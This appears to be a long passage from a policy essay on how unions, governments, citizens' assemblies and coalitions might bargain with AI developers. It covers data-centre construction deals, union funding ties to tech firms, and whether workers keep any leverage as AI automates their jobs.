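| AFL-CIO | 65 unions, including the electricians, nurses and teachers | Does not support it, but wants safeguards |

Unions' positions on AI mostly depend on the work their members do. Hospitals use AI to monitor nurses and, their union says, to justify unsafe staffing, and nurses gain nothing from the boom in data-centre construction. "There is no single voice for labor," the labour educator Arthur Wheaton told Bomey (2026) in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*.

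The conflict is even sharper for drivers. The Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers, want to require a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The companies reply that crashes kill too many people to justify keeping human drivers once the technology is safer. Both sides appeal to public safety, but the Teamsters answer to drivers and the companies to shareholders. If a safety operator's wages made a safer taxi too expensive to run, a union that represented everyone would have to choose between the interests of drivers and those of passengers and pedestrians.

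Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that refusing to build data centres would achieve nothing because "the data centers would still be getting built". This is probably true in the long run, since a contractors' association thinks only about a third of data-centre construction workers are unionised. But McManus claims that his members work on over 90 per cent of American data-centre projects. According to GBCA, a builders' association, OpenAI estimates that its plans require about 20 per cent more skilled tradespeople than currently exist. A joint refusal by the building unions would therefore cause expensive delays, even if it did not stop construction.

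These unions may have more leverage over AI developers than any group of authors or chatbot users. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that the unions could use this leverage to make demands about safety, job protection and how AI companies share their profits. So far they have mostly used it to secure construction jobs and apprenticeships, as their members would expect.

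### A data centre and its neighbours

In April 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced an agreement to build a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. The project should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). Many residents and local lawmakers opposed it. NABTU's president attended the groundbreaking in June with Sam Altman.

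People who live near data centres worry about noise, water shortages and higher electricity bills. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds that states can lose billions of dollars through the tax breaks developers demand. It also complains that job forecasts often don't separate a few years of construction work from permanent positions. Construction workers may accept temporary jobs if another project follows, but residents still have to live near the data centre after the workers leave.

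A deal between a developer and its builders could leave the neighbours out. In an invented example, a data centre would earn its developer 400 million dollars after all construction costs. Builders would gain 75 million compared with their other job prospects, and neighbours would lose 100 million through higher bills and noise. Together, the three groups would gain 375 million, and the developer could easily afford to compensate the neighbours. But it has no reason to if it needs only the builders' cooperation. If it also needed the neighbours' consent, the developer and neighbours would have 400 − 100 = 300 million in gains to share. If they split this equally, the developer would pay the neighbours 250 million, leaving them 150 million better off.

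Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building unions, recommends this kind of bargaining. He told Levy that communities should ask technology companies for better plans or millions of dollars for schools, instead of giving "just a blunt 'no'". This is sensible advice, but a community gets a good deal only if it can credibly refuse, and building unions campaign against the laws that would let it refuse.

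They have also opposed measures that would make data centres pay more of their own costs. According to Levy, unions worked against a moratorium in Maine, standards proposed in Illinois that included making data centres supply their own energy, and an end to Virginia's sales-tax exemption. A union that opposes such measures is asking other people to help pay for its members' jobs, even if, as a builder could reply, strict rules in one state would send the work to another.

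The AFL-CIO, whose members include nurses and teachers as well as builders, took a more balanced position in June 2026. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), its convention demanded that data centres use union labour and that laws make them pay a fair share of their energy and water costs. A federation has more reason than a builders' union to care about electricity bills, because more of its members pay them without getting the construction work. This is some evidence that a broader organisation would take better account of the public. But it would also have to keep its builders as members, and they would probably resist any demand that stopped construction.

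State governments have given opponents of data centres a stronger fallback. Texas halted approvals of new data centres in August 2026, and New York imposed a one-year ban on construction, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. In September, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and five building unions were among the backers of the new American Infrastructure Alliance, which hopes to prevent further moratoriums by helping states write standards. The group's own polling in Ohio found that 67 per cent of people viewed data centres unfavourably and 18 per cent favourably (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). Those numbers flipped when data centres promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The finding serves the group's interests, but it suggests that many opponents would accept a good offer.

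A law could require negotiation, but it would have to name the right parties. MultiState reports that California was considering a bill to make data centres sign "community benefit agreements" with unions and workforce organisations. Residents would need their own representatives, since a building union might accept a deal that offered only jobs.

### Are partnerships with developers influence or capture?

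The AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023. Microsoft (2023) listed three aims: teaching union leaders and workers about AI, giving them a way to advise its developers, and jointly supporting public policies on workers' skills. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for AFL-CIO unions that wanted to organise its staff.

The neutrality framework is probably the most valuable part for unions, because it could help them gain the legal right to bargain. The rest gives them information and a chance to be heard. Nothing in the announcement requires Microsoft to change a product if workers object, and the joint policy work could give the AFL-CIO a reason to avoid public fights with the company.

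The AFT went further by taking money. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give 23 million dollars over five years to a National Academy for AI Instruction, which would train teachers. Union activist Lois Weiner told Truthout that leaders had made such decisions without informed debate among members. The AFT's executive council endorsed the academy in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* on 22 July 2025, two weeks after it was announced publicly. The council promised that the union would remain the academy's "lead educational voice". But neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public that August, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025).

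Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy, wrote that if it worked for teachers, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations". Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer of an AFT local, thinks the national union has since put too much effort into helping teachers adapt to AI and too little into organising them to resist its harmful uses.

The union has still made demands its funders would dislike. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for children under 16, and for a tax on large technology companies (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). In July, delegates voted to limit pupils' use of AI and to campaign for a tax on AI developers. The funding is also only about 2.60 dollars a year for each of the union's 1.8 million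 members, so the AFT could survive without it.

Capture is therefore too strong a word for the AFT's position so far. The larger problem is that the partnership has won little from the companies. Weingarten says they have kept their promise not to influence the training curriculum. But they have been slower to accept the academy's standards for safety, privacy and data security in schools, because meeting them would mean changing their products. A union with the right to bargain could try to make those standards a condition of a contract.

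The building unions have closer ties to developers. OpenAI agreed to put 1.5 million dollars into training and recruitment with NABTU, and Google gave 10 million to a union-backed programme for electricians. According to BlackRock (2026), NABTU also signed a memorandum with the investment firm in August 2026 that promises information about future projects.

These grants probably do not explain the unions' support for data centres, because their members would want the work anyway. A ban on company unions could stop developers from buying the loyalty of a users' union, but it would not stop a union from supporting a developer because its members benefit. The electricians' union may be representing electricians well when it lobbies against what their neighbours want.

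### People who cannot join

Children depend on adults to bargain for them, and teachers are reasonable candidates. The AFT's proposed ban on companion chatbots would protect children without doing much for teachers' pay. Its proposed ban on AI tutors in elementary schools might protect children too, but it would also protect teachers from competition. If an AI tutor turned out to help children learn, the union would be a poor judge of whether to allow it.

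Unions can represent people in many countries. ITF's *Transport unions adopt global principles* describes demands about AI from transport unions representing more than 16.6 million workers worldwide. But these workers share a trade. A broader international body would have to settle disputes between, for example, American electricians who want more data centres and Kenyan data workers who want better pay from the same developers. American building unions have also adopted the industry's argument that the United States must beat China in AI, a position that would make little sense for a body that also represented Chinese people.

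Future generations are harder to represent because they cannot complain. Unions have a mild version of this problem with future members. In 2007, the United Auto Workers accepted lower wages for new hires at Detroit's carmakers while existing workers kept theirs. Those future hires had no vote on the deal. A body bargaining over AI could similarly accept a risk in 2060 in exchange for a payment in 2027, and few people alive in 2027 would have a strong personal reason to stop it.

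An organisation could act as a trustee for these groups. But the groups could not vote out a bad trustee, so courts or an independent agency would have to check its decisions.

### Governments, board seats and assemblies

Elected governments already claim to represent the public, and they have powers that unions lack. They can ban a product, tax a company or stop a data centre from opening, and their rules bind people who never signed a contract. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, Weingarten said that without new laws, unions have to win protections "contract by contract", which leaves out most working Americans.

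Politicians can also respond quickly when voters are angry. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had strongly supported data centres before he halted approvals. But in an election, voters make one choice that covers AI, taxes, abortion and everything else. Union members can vote on a particular contract and strike if their employer ignores them. Regulators can study the details, but they may have to weigh the companies' interests too. American voters are also only a small part of the people affected by American AI, since about 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States.

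**Public directors.** In June 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the US Senate in Michigan that year, proposed that the public appoint or elect a bare majority of the board at every company developing the most advanced AI. Under his campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*, the public would also own half of the largest AI companies, and the returns would fund an annual payment to every American.

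A board majority would give the public control over a company's scope and direction, subjects that a union based on US labour law could not make the company discuss. Public directors could see a model's test results before its release, delay the release, or dismiss a chief executive who hid the results.

El-Sayed's precedents are weaker than the plan suggests. Norway's influence over the energy company Equinor comes from owning about two-thirds of its shares. At each regional Federal Reserve Bank, the central Board of Governors appoints only three of the nine directors. American utility commissions can veto companies' decisions, but they regulate from outside the companies. None of these is a case of the public choosing most of the board of a company it half owns, although Norway's comes fairly close.

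The plan also leaves open whether officials would appoint the directors or citizens would elect them. If the president appointed them, one politician could gain control of every leading AI developer. Elected directors would be more independent, but most voters would know little about the candidates. Either way, directors would need the staff's cooperation, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman. A union, by contrast, cannot direct the company but can organise the people whose work the company needs.

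**Citizens chosen by lot.** *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the campaign group One Project, proposes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from experts, deliberate and set rules for AI. A Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set worldwide limits, and a technical body would turn them into standards.

A lottery can include people who would never join a union or stand for election, and the people it selects have no donors to please. A lottery also works across borders. An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. But it would probably include no screenwriters and nobody living beside an AI data centre, so small groups with a lot to lose need their own organisations, or at least a right to give evidence.

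One Project overstates how much power past assemblies had. It says France's climate convention produced binding recommendations, but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. Irish assemblies helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but voters made the final decisions in referendums. OpenAI paid for experiments in democratic decision-making in 2023, but One Project acknowledges that the results never became binding.

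The Global AI Assembly would therefore depend on governments to enforce its decisions, for example by restricting sales of the advanced chips that developers need. A union can put pressure on a company itself by calling a strike. It also continues to exist after a deal, and its leaders can check whether the company complies, whereas an assembly usually disbands after making its recommendations.

### A coalition of everyone?

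*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closest to uniting the whole public against AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, helped coordinate it, and groups from the left, the right and several faiths ratified it in New Orleans. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama; and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. In all, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

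*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) counts 33 principles in the declaration. They cover people whom a union would struggle to represent. For example, they forbid companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to AI, and they forbid AI development that would severely limit humanity's future options. Signatories also want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

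The coalition's mandate comes from its signatories and from opinion polls. In a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, 80 per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred fast development with light regulation. That is good evidence of a general preference, but few people would say they opposed human control, and the question did not measure what respondents would give up for it.

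Broad principles also make it easier for people who disagree to sign. None of the 33 principles directly addresses data centres, the issue that has most visibly divided American unions. Hardin lists the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute as a supporter, but the institute published its own statement endorsing only the "spirit" of the principles. It added that AI policy must put work at its centre and strengthen collective bargaining.

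The coalition can lobby and advertise. The Future of Life Institute launched a related campaign in early 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. But signatories have not agreed to stop using AI products or to withhold anything else, so a developer that ignores them loses only some public goodwill. The signatories also have not chosen anyone to bargain for them, so if OpenAI offered to accept 20 of the 33 principles, nobody would have the authority to say whether that was enough.

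## Would the leverage last if AI replaces human work?

Steel companies bargained with unions because they could not make steel without steelworkers. AI developers are building software to do much of the work people now do, including that of their own staff. A strike hurts a firm only while the firm needs the strikers, so a developer that succeeded could ignore a strike indefinitely, even one called by a well-run union with full legal rights.

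### The argument step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government little by little, without any AI system seizing power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil, which can make a government rich without the help of most of its citizens. Their arguments are about much more than unions, but the parts that matter here fit together like this:

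1. Companies and governments look after ordinary people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI will be able to replace people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. People whose work nobody needs cannot gain anything by withholding it, and they lose the wages that made them valuable customers.
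5. Votes and laws will not protect them for long, because the companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* writes, "In a world without work, labor organizing isn't feasible." The commenter expects workers to lose their value gradually, and AI companies' staff to lose it a little sooner, because those companies will be the first to use their own tools.

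The evidence that governments look after people because they need them comes mostly from countries that live off natural resources, and it is more mixed than the argument suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

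Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So people can win benefits from a government that does not need their labour, as long as it fears them. Drago and Laine reply that a government can take back what it gave under threat, and that AI surveillance would make revolts easier to stop. Drago and Laine may well be right, but then people's safety depends on more than whether anyone needs their work.

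This argument differs from older worries about machines because it claims that AI can replace people almost everywhere. Looms and calculators each took over a narrow task, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can increasingly do the calculation and also decide which calculation to do. If that becomes true of most jobs, displaced workers will have no obvious other work to move to.

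*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Unions could interrupt it, and Drago and Laine themselves list union pressure among the things that might slow automation. But if a union slows down one company, that company's rivals can carry on.

### A worker the firm can copy

The bargaining formula shows how automation could defeat a union. In the earlier example, ten people got 35 by bargaining together and only 15 by bargaining one at a time, because the firm could replace any one of them at a cost of 2 but could not easily replace all ten.

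Suppose instead that an AI system can do one person's job, and each copy costs 2. The firm can replace all ten people for 20 and clear 80. The surplus from keeping them is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, and an equal split gives the group 10 + 5 = 15. Its members would get the same total by bargaining individually, so bargaining through the union no longer gains them anything.

AI may still strengthen workers for a while, if it makes them more productive before it can do without them. These invented figures follow one group through that change:

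| What AI can do | Firm earns with the group | Firm earns without it | Group could earn elsewhere | Group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Help the group | 200 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Nearly replace the group | 300 | 280 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Fully replace the group | 300 | 300 | 2 | 2 |

The group's outside earnings fall too, because other employers can buy the same AI. In the last row there is no surplus to share, so the group gets only what it could earn alone.

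Rising pay is poor evidence that workers' leverage will last. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Winning higher pay for union members could even speed up their replacement by AI. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's job for 10,000 dollars a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. A raise would widen that gap and give the firm another reason to switch. Contract terms on how an employer introduces AI, like those the hotel workers won, would therefore protect members better than a raise.

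### How much time is left?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. They still employ engineers to direct the AI and check its work, but forecasters disagree widely about how long that will last.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), says a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

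A "superhuman AI researcher" here means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the best humans in the world and give up AI. Human researchers could still have leverage at that point. Suppose a developer makes 100 units of progress a year with both, 60 with AI alone and 50 with people alone. It would rather keep the AI, so the AI meets the definition. Yet a strike would still reduce the developer's progress by 40 per cent, and few developers in a close race could ignore that.

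The forecast's main evidence has a similar limit. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. A union would need to know how much Anthropic would slow down without its staff, whereas this figure estimates how much it would slow down without AI.

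The forecast has also changed quickly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. At that point, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters had good reason to update on METR's estimate, but a forecast that can move this far in three months could move again in either direction.

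The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

The two dates could both be right because they are for different things. Full automation includes physical work, and for 2027 Erdil predicts only that AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. AI researchers could lose their leverage more than a decade before electricians do. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) also argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

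Hollywood's writers and actors have contracts that run until 2030. If Erdil is right about 2040, the writers could negotiate three more four-year contracts before then. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the Hollywood unions may have much less to bargain with when the current contracts expire, and Google DeepMind's staff might never negotiate a first contract while the company still needs them.

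The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted that unions could organise in time, and suggested a looser association of machine-learning workers across all the companies, modelled on how scientists organised after the atomic bomb. Like the Alphabet Workers Union, the association could start without winning a union election, but companies would have no duty to bargain with it.

### Jobs that never appeared

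Employment figures fit the argument so far but do not prove it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than hired and then let go.

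The researchers warn that AI may not fully explain the gap, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have widened it. The estimate also depends heavily on which years set the trend. The 1.5 million figure uses 2005 to 2019, while *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, uses 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap about twice as large.

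The timing is another reason for caution. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so AI can hardly have started the decline. But these industries' output kept growing as employment shrank, so employers evidently found ways to produce more with fewer people.

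Studies of young workers link the change to AI more directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, even after allowing for firm-wide shocks. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it.

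*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

Drago and Laine expected replacement to begin roughly this way. They thought most firms would avoid mass layoffs and stop hiring juniors instead. A union has trouble resisting that, because the people who lose out never become members. Existing members keep their jobs and may not notice much until colleagues retire and nobody replaces them.

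### The dockworkers who accepted machines

Unions have survived mechanisation before, and some did well out of it. In 1960 the union of dockworkers on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery and drop work rules that had kept extra people on the job. In return, the employers paid into a fund for the workers and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines. Containers later eliminated a great many dock jobs, but the union remained powerful and its members well paid.

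The dockworkers could make this deal because employers still needed them to operate the new equipment. A crane greatly increased what employers could earn with the union's cooperation, but it earned nothing during a strike. An AI system that can work without people increases the firm's earnings during a strike too.

The precedent would carry over only if developers kept depending on some group that could stop the whole operation. The electricians and pipefitters who build data centres are the best candidates, at least until robots can do their work. They might share what they won with others, but the dockworkers' deal protected registered members and did little for casual workers or for people who would have found work on the docks later.

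### Will people always know something AI needs?

Vincent and colleagues give a different reason to expect the leverage to last. They think AI will keep needing new information from people with many different motives, and that these people may stop providing it in good faith if they have no stake in the result.

Some information will probably stay scarce. A developer cannot work out from old text what happened at yesterday's council meeting or how patients feel on a new drug. Developers already pay well for specialists' judgement on work that computers cannot check, and Drago and Laine think taste and local knowledge might give people an advantage for years.

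But scarcity helps a large group only if the developer needs most of its members. A random sample of about 1,000 people is enough to estimate a country's preferences to within about three percentage points, whether the country has five million people or 300 million. A developer that wanted to know what people liked could pay a thousand of them and ignore everyone else. AI might also collect some of this information itself, through cameras, sensors or conversations with customers. A bargaining body whose leverage came from scarce information could still be a genuine union, since it would have something to withhold, but it might represent a few reporters and doctors rather than the public.

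### Voters, customers and neighbours

People do not get all their power from work. Retired people cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections will continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law is. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to please its citizens. Most governments are still far from that point. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent from oil. They suggest watching the corporate tax share as a warning sign. For votes to replace strikes as leverage, voters would have to keep control of governments through elections even if that share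 rose a long way.

Customers are in a weaker position because most people pay for what they buy out of their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, which gives companies good reason to care what people want. But if wages disappeared and the government did not replace them, a boycott would threaten very little revenue. AI developers could also earn a growing share of their revenue from other companies.

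Neighbours of data centres might become more powerful. Their leverage comes from land, water and electricity, which AI developers will need even if they employ nobody. In the earlier example, neighbours who would lose 100 million dollars from a data centre worth 400 million could bargain for a gain of 150 million. If better AI raised the centre's value to 4 billion dollars, they would gain 1.95 billion.

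That assumes the developer has nowhere else to build. If it could earn 3.9 billion dollars at another site where nobody objected, there would be no surplus to share, and the neighbours could get nothing beyond compensation for their losses. To get more, they would need a legal right to refuse and an agreement with other communities not to undercut one another. Such an alliance would be much like a union, because its members would jointly withhold something and bargain over the terms of supplying it. An organisation that won rules for AI developers through elections would be closer to a political party or a lobby, even if it called itself a union.

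### Getting lasting terms early

A group that expects to lose its leverage can try to turn it into something permanent. Norway did something similar by putting its oil revenue into a national fund, now worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. It already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway, because few have institutions as good.

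An ordinary union contract is a poor way to do this because it expires, whereas ownership could last longer. Suppose that while AI is only helping the group in the table above, the firm earns 200 a year and the group can get 55. The group could instead take 45 in pay and a permanent claim to 5 per cent of the firm's earnings, which would bring in another 10, so the firm would pay the same total that year. Once AI replaced the group and the firm earned 300, the claim would pay 15 a year, compared with the 2 that members could earn elsewhere.

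An ownership claim would work only if a court enforced it after the firm had stopped needing the people who held it. The firm could try to weaken the claim by issuing new shares, moving its profits to another company or lobbying to change the law. Seats on the board would help the owners notice these moves, but the owners would still depend on judges and legislators to stop them.

Public ownership could spread the benefit beyond one group of workers, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government collected the profits from AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government much more than it depended on them. Shares or rights that individuals held directly would reduce this risk, as long as the government could not easily take them away.

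Bargaining bodies can change form as their leverage changes. A union that had won shares for its members might become an investment fund with elected trustees, and one that had won legal rights might become a watchdog that took companies to court. But a fund or a watchdog can only defend what an earlier agreement or law provides. If its members wanted something new from an AI developer, they would need leverage, such as votes or control of land the developer needs.
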